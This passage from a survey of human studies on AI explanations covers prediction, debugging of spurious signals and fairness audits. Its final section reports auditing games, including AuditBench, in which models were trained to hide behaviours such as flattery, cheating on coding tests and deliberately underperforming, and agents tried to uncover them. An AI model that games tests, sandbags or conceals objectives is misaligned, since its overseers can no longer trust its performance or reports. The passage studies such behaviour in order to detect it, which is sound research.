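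Two of the edited reviews show how an explanation of one case may or may not help people predict another. One reviewer wrote that a film "pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model classified as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the words that LIME weighted most positively. After seeing LIME or a prototype, five of six people correctly predicted that the output would stay positive, compared with three of six before. In another review, the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced it with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and didn't help people with the new sentence.

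Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. A rating of 5 instead of 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in correct predictions of −2.9 to 5.2 points for reviews and −2.6 to 5.3 points for incomes. The composite display was among the highest rated but did not clearly improve prediction.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people far more opportunity to learn. Its 173 participants spent about 90 minutes with models that detect fake hotel reviews. They guessed the output for each review, then edited the text to lower the model's confidence and watched the confidence change as they typed. On average, each participant saw the model's response to about 225 texts. Some participants also saw highlighted words during training, but never during the test.

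None of the explanations significantly helped people predict a model's outputs. For BERT, a neural network, people without explanations correctly predicted 57.1% of outputs, and those who had seen LIME's highlights predicted 56.4%. The interval for the difference runs from −5.5 to 5.4 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. Even for a simple model that only adds up word weights, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

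Explanations did help people edit reviews to change a model's output, which a study that measured only prediction would have missed. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-weight model to imitate BERT, then showed some participants its weights as highlights, along with the 20 words that counted most towards each answer. In the test, these participants changed BERT's output on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations. Someone who knows a few influential words can push the output in one direction by adding or deleting them, but predicting the output requires weighing those words against all the others in the review.

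### Why images of leaves helped and images of foxes did not

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments on images, each with about 240 participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and the model's outputs, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. A further group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, to check whether any coloured overlay would make people more engaged.

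The first model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, people without heatmaps correctly predicted 62.9% of its outputs, and people who had trained with Grad-CAM, one of six heatmap methods, predicted 84.1%. The second model sorted leaves into two plant families that laypeople could not easily tell apart. People without heatmaps scored 78.6%, and those with SmoothGrad scored 86.3%. The third model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped significantly. The group without heatmaps scored 58.8%, and the groups with heatmaps scored between 54.1% and 62.6%.

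After seeing the results, Colin and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure. The fox heatmaps were at least as faithful to the model and at least as simple as the others, but the regions they marked looked much alike in the two kinds of fox. A heatmap that marks the ears shows that the model used the ears, but not whether it used their length, shape or colour. In the husky images, the marked region was snow, so it was easy to tell what mattered. This explanation is plausible, but three sets of images that differ in many ways cannot establish it.

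Prior knowledge of the task cannot fully explain these results. Leaves and fake reviews are both discovery tasks for laypeople, but heatmaps improved simulation for leaves while highlights did not for reviews. People can recognise both dogs and foxes, yet explanations helped only with dogs. It may matter more whether a person can turn the explanation into a short rule about things they can see and name. People may still need knowledge to do that. Someone who has studied foxes might know how their ears differ and get more out of the same heatmap, but Colin and colleagues did not test experts.

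### Guessing the model's answer from the true answer

Prior knowledge can also hide the benefit of an explanation. Someone who knows the true answer can predict an accurate model by assuming that it is right. Suppose a person answers a yes/no task correctly with probability a, the model does so with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the person gives their own answer as the prediction, the expected simulation score is

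s = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

For an easy task, a is close to 1 and s is close to p. If the model is right 95% of the time, people can predict its answers about 95% of the time without knowing how it works, and explanations can add at most five points. More knowledge of the task therefore leaves less room for explanations to improve predictions, the opposite of its expected effect on decisions.

The formula also fits the results for fake reviews. People classify these reviews correctly about 60% of the time and BERT about 90%, so the expected score is 58%, almost exactly what participants scored without explanations. They could have reached that score by guessing whether each review was genuine, without learning anything about BERT. But 58% leaves plenty of room for improvement, so a ceiling effect cannot explain why the explanations failed on this task.

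Hase and Bansal avoided the ceiling in forward simulation by choosing cases so that the model was wrong on half. Colin and colleagues did the same for the dogs and foxes. With p = 0.5, the formula gives 50% regardless of how much people know. But such a test overrepresents errors. If explanations raised the score by 10 points on these cases and the whole gain came from predicting the model's errors, the gain would shrink to two points for a model that is wrong on 10% of cases.

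In the proxy task of Buçinca and colleagues, participants were told the true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's answer. The AI was right on about three quarters of the meals, so they could have scored about 75% by assuming it was always right, but they scored 64%. Either they did not think of this strategy or the explanations led them away from it. Without a comparison group that saw no explanations, we can't tell which.

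### Language models in place of people

Simulation studies need many participants, so researchers have begun to use language models in place of people. In *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a language model acts as the simulator. It reads a description of the task and some examples with the tested model's outputs and explanations, then predicts the tested model's outputs for new texts. The explanations were based on concepts, each described by a few typical words. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, 24,560 experimental settings cost about 7 dollars. The methods for finding concepts ranked in much the same order with three different simulators. Poché and colleagues cited earlier evidence that such results correlate with human studies, but acknowledged that nobody had shown that people would produce the same ranking.

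When the simulator could see the class names, explanations made no detectable difference, which suggested that the simulator was classifying the texts itself. The researchers therefore hid the names in some experiments, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example, and in those experiments the explanations clearly helped.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues examined both versions with four newer simulators and added feature attributions and written reasons. The tested model was wrong on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. Simulators given only the task description and the class names, and none of the tested model's outputs, scored above 70% on several datasets. Even a simulator that matched all of the model's correct answers would have to match 40% of its errors to reach 70% (0.5 +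 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably the simulators and the tested model misclassified some of the same texts.

Adding explanations changed little. Three of the four simulators improved slightly, while Llama-3.1-8B got worse. On IMDB film reviews, the simulators almost always gave the true label, whatever else they saw. On short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept for dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and another with "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", but both methods scored 71.2% on average. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the tested model generally lowered its score.

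Hiding the class names creates a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues created an explanation containing only the name of the predicted class, from which the simulator learns that "Class_0" means "surgeon". It outscored every real concept method, even though it contains no information about how the tested model decides. Once the simulator knows which name belongs to which label, it can again classify the texts itself.

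If an explanation doesn't help a simulator that sees the class names, that is therefore poor evidence that it would fail with people, because the simulator may already do the task well without it. When the names are hidden, a gain may only mean that the explanation revealed them. This objection applies to the ranking in *ConSim*, because the clear gains there came from the experiments with hidden names. In the new results, explanations did sometimes help simulators, most clearly when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and the simulators could rely less on prior knowledge.

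The 2026 experiments used only models with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, but it might also classify the texts so well without them that explanations matter even less. Poché and colleagues recommend using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, where the simulator would be much like the laypeople who sorted leaves.

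## Finding faults in a model

A developer who can predict a model's outputs may still not notice that its rule is wrong. Faults that cause wrong answers in testing are easy to notice, but reliance on a spurious signal is harder to find because the test data usually contain the signal too. If one hospital supplied most of the scans of sick patients, a model can learn to rely on that hospital's tag in the corner of the image and still be right on most test scans. An explanation that highlights the tag could reveal the problem, but only if the viewer notices the tag and realises what it means.

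### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known evidence that people can use explanations to find faults in a model comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier. It learned to tell wolves from huskies from 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

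Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten predictions from the wolf-husky classifier. It got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

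| Students (of 27) | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 | 25 |

The increase in students who mentioned snow is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if as many students as possible had changed their minds in the opposite direction, the p value would be about 0.002. The drop in trust is less certain, with a p value between 0.02 and 0.09 depending on how many students changed their minds each way.

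However, no comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations. Twelve students had already worked out the role of snow from the predictions alone, and others might have done so on a second look, especially after being asked how the algorithm worked. The students were also unusually well prepared, since all had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations.

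Their experiments on text involved people without this training. A classifier had learned to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, partly by relying on words in the message headers. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the posts (88.6%) and higher on the web pages (69.0%). Workers on Mechanical Turk compared explanations from both versions for six documents, and most picked the one that did better on the web pages, though accuracy on the held-out posts alone would have favoured the other.

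In another experiment, workers repaired the faulty classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten posts, with up to ten important words per post, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers. After a third round they had 250 classifiers, which on average did better on the web pages than the original. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier and removed about 200 words. The workers largely agreed on what to remove. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

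These workers knew nothing about machine learning, but they knew which words relate to religion. The instructions also told them that some words should be removed, so they didn't have to discover that the classifier was faulty. The highlights probably still mattered, because in an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data without noticing the serious problems.

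"Posting" was also easy to notice because it appeared in 22% of the training examples. Ten randomly chosen examples have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.78¹⁰) of including it at least once. For a hospital tag that appears on 2% of scans, the chance is only 18%. Ribeiro and colleagues partly addressed this problem with rare features by selecting examples that together cover the features the model uses most. People chose the better classifier more often with these examples than with random ones.

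### Wrong answers as the main clue

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested several kinds of model fault on 54 people, more than 80% of whom had experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

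Participants judged a sound dog-breed classifier and three faulty cases: a model whose last layer of weights had been reset to random values, a model trained on randomised labels, and the sound model tested on breeds it had never learned. They clearly rejected the model in all three faulty cases, basing their decisions mainly on the wrong breed names and rarely on the heatmaps. Because they could see what breed a dog was, they could find these faults without an explanation.

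The heatmaps might not have helped with mislabelled training data anyway. In a separate test on pictures of birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. They then compared two models' heatmaps for the same picture, where one model was trained with the right label for it and the other with the wrong one. The two heatmaps scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

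The remaining model relied on backgrounds. Every beagle in its training data stood in a canyon, for example, and every pug on a highway. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so the predicted breeds were presumably mostly right and offered little evidence of the fault. The average ratings depended on the heatmap method.

| Heatmap method | Sound model | Model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
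| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With Gradient and SmoothGrad, participants rated the faulty model well below the sound one, so they probably learned something from the heatmaps. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher. Ratings of this model varied much more than those of the other faulty models, and some participants recommended selling it. Yet with every method, most participants said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Some participants evidently noticed that the heatmap looked wrong but did not conclude that the model was unfit for sale.

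The study may make this fault look easier to find than it usually is. Participants explained each rating by choosing from ready-made answers, one of which was that the heatmap had not highlighted the expected part of the picture. That answer hints at what to check. Participants also judged several models, whereas a developer often has only one and cannot compare its heatmaps with those of a sound model. Because everyone saw heatmaps, the study cannot show how people would have rated the models without them.

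### Telling people what to suspect

A later experiment included a group without explanations and varied what people knew about the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They told some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals and did not tell the rest. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on the same scale from 1 to 5.

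The experiment compared SmoothGrad's heatmaps with two other kinds of explanation. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, that a user defines with example pictures. The other method, based on influence functions, ranks the training pictures by how much they affected the model's prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

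| Shown with the prediction | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who had not been told about spurious signals gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with every kind of explanation, while the control group gave it a 4. The differences were statistically significant, so the explanations made people more cautious, although they did not reject the model. The ranked training pictures also lowered the rating of the sound model, so they may have made people more cautious about models in general.

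Among people who had been warned, only those with TCAV rejected the faulty model. The warning did not help without an explanation, since the control group rated the faulty model higher than the sound one (4 versus 3).

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people can use explanations to confirm a visible spurious signal if they already know what it is. The median ratings support an even more cautious conclusion. With TCAV, the warning lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2 and that of the sound model from 4 to 3, so the gap between them stayed at one point. With SmoothGrad, the gap was also one point with or without the warning. The warning may therefore have made people with TCAV stricter with every model without making them better at telling a faulty one from a sound one. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, because they can hide changes in how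 many people gave each rating.

The two experiments suggest that debugging draws on at least two kinds of prior knowledge. One is knowledge of the task, which includes the right answer and the features that ought to matter. The other is knowledge of the fault, or what might be wrong with this particular model. Chen and colleagues' theory of prior knowledge explains success at debugging mainly by knowledge of the task. In the 2020 experiment, that knowledge was enough to reject a model that called a beagle a pug. It is much less useful when the model names the right breed for a bad reason. Most people know that a canyon doesn't make a dog a beagle, but they have to suspect the background before they can use that knowledge. Even knowledge of the fault was not enough with SmoothGrad or the ranked training pictures.

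### False alarms

One reason may be that the explanations were poor evidence, even for someone who knew what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues tested this without participants, using X-rays of hands and knees as well as pictures of dogs. They pasted a hospital tag onto all the training pictures of one class, such as hands of children before puberty. To check that the resulting model relied on the tag, they calculated a spurious score:

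score = P(the model predicts the tagged class after someone adds the tag | it did not predict that class before)

If a model classifies 100 hands as older than pre-puberty and adding the tag changes 90 of those answers to pre-puberty, its score is 0.9. The study counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then gave both models pictures with the tag and measured how similar each heatmap was to one that marks only the tag, which would be ideal for the faulty model. High similarity is a correct detection for the faulty model but a false alarm for the sound one, which doesn't rely on the tag. These are the results for SmoothGrad.

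| Pictures | Faulty model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knees | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

For the knee and dog images, the sound and faulty models' heatmaps were almost equally similar to the ideal heatmap. With the simple gradient method, the sound model's dog heatmaps were more similar to the ideal (0.76) than the faulty model's were (0.71). A tester who knows about the tag and sees it highlighted can therefore conclude little about whether the model is faulty.

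Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are faulty because they rely on a hospital tag, and that heatmaps highlight the tag for 9 of these 10 models and for 63 of the 90 sound ones. A tester who rejects every model with a highlighted tag will reject 72 models, of which only 9 are faulty. A highlighted tag therefore raises the probability of a fault only from 10% to 12.5%. A person who ignores such heatmaps may be judging the evidence correctly, even though a researcher would record that they failed to detect the fault.

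TCAV was less prone to false alarms in these tests, which could explain why it did best with people who had been told about the signal. But TCAV can only measure concepts that someone has defined, so to test whether a model relies on the tag, the user must first suspect the tag and collect pictures that contain it. TCAV's scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints in X-rays of hands, did not differ detectably between sound and faulty models.

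Software can look for concepts by itself, for example by cutting pictures into segments and testing each group of similar segments. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, it separated out the tag in only 25% of the pictures and did not work for a striped pattern or a blurred background.

Heatmaps can highlight the tag only in pictures that contain it. On pictures without the tag, SmoothGrad's heatmaps for the sound and faulty models had a similarity of 0.33 to 0.41. Adebayo and colleagues regard values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two models' heatmaps differed. But a developer with only one model cannot make this comparison, and a heatmap of an untagged picture does not suggest that tags are the problem.

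The ranked training pictures could even be falsely reassuring. A common check is whether the most influential training pictures share a class with the picture being explained. More of them matched when the model relied on a spurious signal, so the faulty model looked better.

Heatmaps barely show some signals, even when a person knows about them and the picture contains them. For a model that relied on a blurred background, similarity to the ideal heatmap was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and kinds of picture. TCAV did not detect the blur either. So the experiments with people were a fairly favourable test of explanations when the fault was a visible object or pattern.

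### Missing information and unused information

When people fail to find a fault, the explanation may lack the necessary information, or people may not use it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces SimEvals, a method for distinguishing these cases. It trains a program on the displays participants would see, with the right answers, and tests it on new displays. If the program does well, the displays contain the information, but if it does badly, people will probably do badly too.

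They applied this to a fault in income data. For 10% of the adults who earned more than $50,000, they replaced the recorded age with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The program had to detect from a model's predictions and explanations whether the training data contained this fault. They gave it explanations for between 1 and 1,000 adults at a time. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature and can therefore display those contributions directly.

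Chen, Johnson and colleagues also recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 for each kind of display. They saw scatter plots that summarised 1,000 adults, practised on 15 examples with feedback and then judged 15 more without it.

| Shown with the prediction | Program, 1 adult | Program, 10 adults | Program, 1,000 adults | People, 1,000 adults (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63% | 84% | 100% | 67% (56 to 79) |
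| GAM contributions | 65% | 88% | 100% | 64% (57 to 72) |
| LIME | 55% | 57% | 76% | 48% (43 to 53) |
| Nothing | 58% | 57% | 67% | 41% (36 to 46) |

LIME's explanations contained little information about this fault, so the workers' poor results with LIME do not show that they misread the explanations. Workers who saw SHAP or the GAM had enough information for a perfect score but used only part of it. They still did significantly better than workers who saw LIME or only the predictions.

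People without explanations did worse than chance. They may have learned a misleading pattern from the 15 practice examples, which would be easy if the predictions alone contained little information. Feedback can thus give people false beliefs about a fault as well as true ones.

The number of adults also made a large difference. With a single SHAP explanation, the program was right only 63% of the time, because one adult aged 38 is not suspicious. The fault becomes visible when many high earners have exactly the same age. A developer who reads explanations one at a time may never find such a fault, however much they know about incomes. The problem here is how the display presents the information, which fits the view based on the effort of checking.

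SimEvals does not cover unexpected faults. The program and the workers both trained on examples with the right answers, so they resemble the people whom Adebayo and colleagues told about spurious signals. A perfect score means that the displays contain enough information to recognise a known fault, but not that anyone would notice it without knowing what to look for.

### Data scientists and lists of concepts

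Kaur and colleagues (2020) gave data scientists a less specific task. According to Chen, Johnson and colleagues, who based their income experiment on this study, participants explored a model with SHAP and GAM tools and suggested what might be wrong with it. They knew to look for problems but not which ones to expect. Four of the 11 participants mentioned the missing ages, and three mentioned redundant features (columns that contain the same information).

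With only 11 participants, four detections are compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 15% to 65%. The study also had no group without explanations, so some participants might have found the faults by inspecting the data. Still, its results make it unlikely that professional experience alone solves the problem. The program's perfect scores suggest that such tools can display enough information to find the missing ages, yet most of the data scientists did not mention the missing ages. The four out of 11 result is not directly comparable with the Mechanical Turk workers' 67% of correct answers, because those workers only had to say whether a known fault was present and could expect to get half of the answers right by guessing.

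A more recent approach makes faults easier to find by giving people a list to check. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studies image classifiers that score a picture for a set of concepts, then predict its class from those scores alone. A bird classifier might use "long beak" and "webbed feet", but also "beach". An expert reads the list of concepts and marks those the classifier should not use.

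Deleting the marked concepts is often not enough. Other concepts may contain some of the same information, as "sand" would if the expert deleted "beach". The model may also have relied on the deleted concepts so much that it performs badly without them. Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrain the model on reweighted data. Waterbirds on grass get a higher weight than waterbirds on a beach, so the background no longer predicts the class. They also alter some of the pictures to weaken the connection further. The method raised accuracy by up to 26% compared with the original model on the group of pictures where the model did worst. They tested it with feedback from people and from a language model.

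This improvement mainly measures how well the repair works once someone has marked the right concepts. The researchers already knew about the spurious signals in the test data, and the users' task was to mark unwanted concepts. Still, a list changes what people need to know, because they don't have to think of the spurious concepts themselves. A bird expert who reads "beach" can see that it has nothing to do with the species, much as the Mechanical Turk workers could see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. An expert can also keep a concept that looks spurious if they know it will remain reliable where they plan to use the model.

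The list of concepts helps only if it includes the fault in a form people can recognise. A striped pattern or a scanner's characteristic noise may have no obvious name, and Enouen and Galhotra note that in some of these models the concept scores contain information that the concepts' names do not reveal. Researchers still need to test whether a list makes people notice a fault when nobody has asked them to look for one. They could show half of the participants a list of concepts and the other half heatmaps, and ask both groups only whether the model is ready to use.

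## Auditing a model against a standard

A developer usually debugs a model by comparing its answers with the right ones. An auditor checks whether the model meets a standard, such as a ban on using race, and may never learn the right answer in any single case. For example, an auditor can establish that a defendant's race changed a prediction about reoffending, even though nobody can know yet whether the defendant will reoffend.

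In theory, explanations should suit auditing well. A ban on using race, for example, restricts the model's rule, and by Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues, people can learn about that rule without knowing the true answers. The auditor needs to know the standard and which features are relevant to it.

Other standards concern outcomes. Under the 80% rule in American anti-discrimination law, an acceptance rate for one group that is less than four fifths of another's is evidence of discrimination. A lender that approves 60% of men should therefore approve at least 48% of women. An auditor can check this by counting decisions, but not from an explanation of one refusal.

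### Disagreement about the standard

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 Mechanical Turk workers to judge the fairness of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Half saw predictions from a model that was trained on real court data and counted being African American as a sign of risk. The other half saw predictions from a model trained on data that the researchers had altered to remove most of this bias. Each person saw one of four kinds of explanation: the weight of each feature, reoffending rates for each category of defendant, similar past defendants, or a counterfactual.

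Participants rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. For two of the six defendants, changing only their race would have reversed the first model's prediction. Participants rated these two predictions as less fair than the other four (p < 0.001). The gap was larger with counterfactual explanations than with feature weights (p = 0.02). The counterfactual explanations stated outright that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction.

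Participants could give a low rating without detecting racial bias. The predictions that depended on race were all close calls, and the model's average confidence in them was only 52%. People who saw similar past defendants could have objected to the weak evidence instead, and one participant did complain that barely half of the matching defendants had reoffended. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations improved judgement.

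About a third of participants considered it fair or neutral to use race as a factor, and on average they did not rate the biased model as less fair than the altered one. Counterfactual explanations lowered fairness ratings mainly among people who thought using race was unfair. This suggests that two people can understand the same accurate explanation and still disagree about whether the model passes the audit, because they apply different standards. Professional auditors who take their standard from the law should disagree less.

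The evidence that people's views changed the effect of explanations is fairly weak. The researchers had expected counterfactual explanations to be especially good at exposing the first model's bias, but this effect was not significant in their test (p = 0.66). It became significant (p = 0.03) only after they added participants' views to the analysis and removed nonsignificant terms. They also asked about these views after participants had given their ratings, so the explanations may have influenced the answers.

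### Direct discrimination and proxies

A model that doesn't use a protected feature such as gender can still discriminate by using a proxy, a feature that correlates with the protected one. An explanation may then highlight only the proxy, so an auditor has to know about the correlation to recognise the problem. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 350 online participants, who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time.

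The loans were real, but the researchers assigned each applicant a gender so that men repaid more often than women. One model used gender directly. Another used the applicant's university, and several of the universities were women's colleges. In each round of ten applicants, the AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The women's approval rate was therefore 67% of the men's, which breaks the 80% rule.

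Some participants saw a chart of how much each feature counted for or against the applicant. Nobody mentioned fairness during the first round. Before the second, the researchers explained the 80% rule to everyone and said that the model had broken it. Some participants with the university model also saw which colleges were associated with women, while the rest learned only that models can discriminate through proxies. The table shows the significant changes. "More equal" means that the approval rates for women and men moved closer together.

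| What the comparison adds | Gender model: noticing unfairness | Gender model: decisions | University model: noticing unfairness | University model: decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, before any disclosure | More | Less equal | No change | Less equal |
| Disclosure of bias, without explanations | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Disclosure of bias and of the women's colleges, without explanations | n/a | n/a | More | No change |
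| Disclosure of bias, with explanations | No change | No change | More | More equal |
| Disclosure of bias and of the women's colleges, with explanations | n/a | n/a | More | More equal |
| Explanations and disclosure together, compared with neither | More | No change | More | No change |

Explanations helped people notice discrimination when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed only the university. The prior-knowledge account predicts this, since most people recognise gender as a forbidden reason but may not know which colleges admit only women. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to find discrimination in the charts.

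Noticing the problem did not make decisions fairer. In both versions, people with explanations approved fewer women than people without them, although their decisions were still more equal than the AI's. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people justify the AI's predictions. For example, one participant saw that a women's college had counted against an applicant and wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

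The disclosures made decisions more equal among people who saw explanations of the university model. But these decisions were not significantly more equal than those of people who saw neither explanations nor disclosures, so the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations. People may not have needed to know which colleges were for women, since a general warning about proxies also made decisions more equal.

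Explanations led participants to reject more women, which made their decisions less equal but also more accurate, because women in the researchers' data repaid less often than men. A study that measured only accuracy would have found that explanations helped.

However, the scoring may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the AI. When participants mentioned gender in their written reasons about a female applicant, they tended to predict that she would repay or to answer "neutral". If the AI had predicted late repayment, the researchers counted a "neutral" answer as a rejection of the applicant, even though the participant had not endorsed the AI's prediction.

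Two other experiments summarised by Goyal and colleagues also suggest that explanations affect opinions more than judgement. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) found that people considered an AI less fair when the explanation highlighted a protected feature. The less fair they considered it, the more often they overruled it, even when this made the decisions less fair. Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) studied bids in a rental housing market. Explanations led people to make less fair decisions, and the effect continued after they no longer saw the AI's predictions or explanations.

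All of these participants judged one case at a time, which is a poor way to audit outcomes. Participants in the loan experiment saw only five men and five women per round. An auditor would need about 95 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 60% and 40% at the usual 5% significance threshold. With that many decisions, the auditor wouldn't need an explanation to detect the difference. An auditor who can run the model could also change an applicant's gender and see whether the prediction changes. This would expose the first loan model but not the second, which doesn't receive gender as an input.

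### Human teams and AI auditors

Auditors of language models have to search more widely, because they may not know which standard the model breaks. For example, a chatbot that seems helpful might favour one country's interests when it discusses foreign policy. In an auditing game, researchers train an undesirable behaviour into a model, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

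*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective in a game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. People can therefore succeed at such an audit, but four teams are too few to estimate how often, because three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

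Human teams are hard to recruit and cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor. The agent is a language model that can use tools over many steps. The results show how much a tool helped this agent. A person would bring different knowledge to the same tool and might benefit more or less from it.

Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or expressing scepticism about AI regulation. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and another language model checked whether any was right. Because the agent had ten guesses, it could succeed without being confident of the answer.

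The tools were either white-box or black-box. White-box tools read or change the model's internal activity. They included the sparse autoencoder, which Guo and colleagues also used, and the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. For example, one gives the model raw text to continue instead of a question, and another has it write the user's next message.

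How much the white-box tools helped depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. The table gives the agent's success rates for models that learned from documents describing the behaviour and for models that learned from example conversations.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Learned from documents | Learned from conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | about 34% |
| White-box tools (average of five) | 46.9% | about 34% |

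The average combines very different results. One white-box tool, which tries to make the model more honest by altering its internal activity, did 11 points worse than ordinary chat on the models that learned from documents, so the other four averaged about 51%. Each group contained only 14 models, so a single behaviour could have a large effect. The agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 14 of 16 with the activation oracle. This difference alone would raise the oracle's average by almost six points.

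Black-box tools did better when the agent had help using them. When the agent wrote its own inputs for these tools, it succeeded in about 35% of runs across all 56 models, no more often than with ordinary chat. When another language model wrote many varied inputs and the agent read the results, the success rate rose to between 52% and 58%. With this help, the text-continuation tool reached 86.6% on the documents group in the table.

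The table covers only half of the models. The other half had learned the same behaviours in the same two ways but admitted to them less readily. On these, white-box tools lowered success by an average of 3.5 points for models that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for those that had learned from conversations. For the conversation group, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A tool's success with one group of models is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a model whose history the auditor doesn't know.

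### Evidence that the agent did not use

The agent sometimes had the evidence it needed and still failed. One model wrote code that cheated on programming tests, and the sparse autoencoder showed patterns related to programming competitions. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check for cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the agent interpreted it as flattery.

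The workers who looked for missing ages in income data with SHAP had a similar problem, since the display contained more information than they used. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the difficulty as forming the right hypothesis. The agent can easily check whether evidence fits a guess, but it first has to choose that guess from many possibilities. Prior knowledge, such as having seen other models cheat on tests, could help a human auditor make that choice. AuditBench does not measure this because it has no human auditors.

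Tools also drew the agent away from better strategies. When it could read summaries of earlier test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with ordinary chat. The tool meant to increase honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated these false leads.

### When the model's own reason is false

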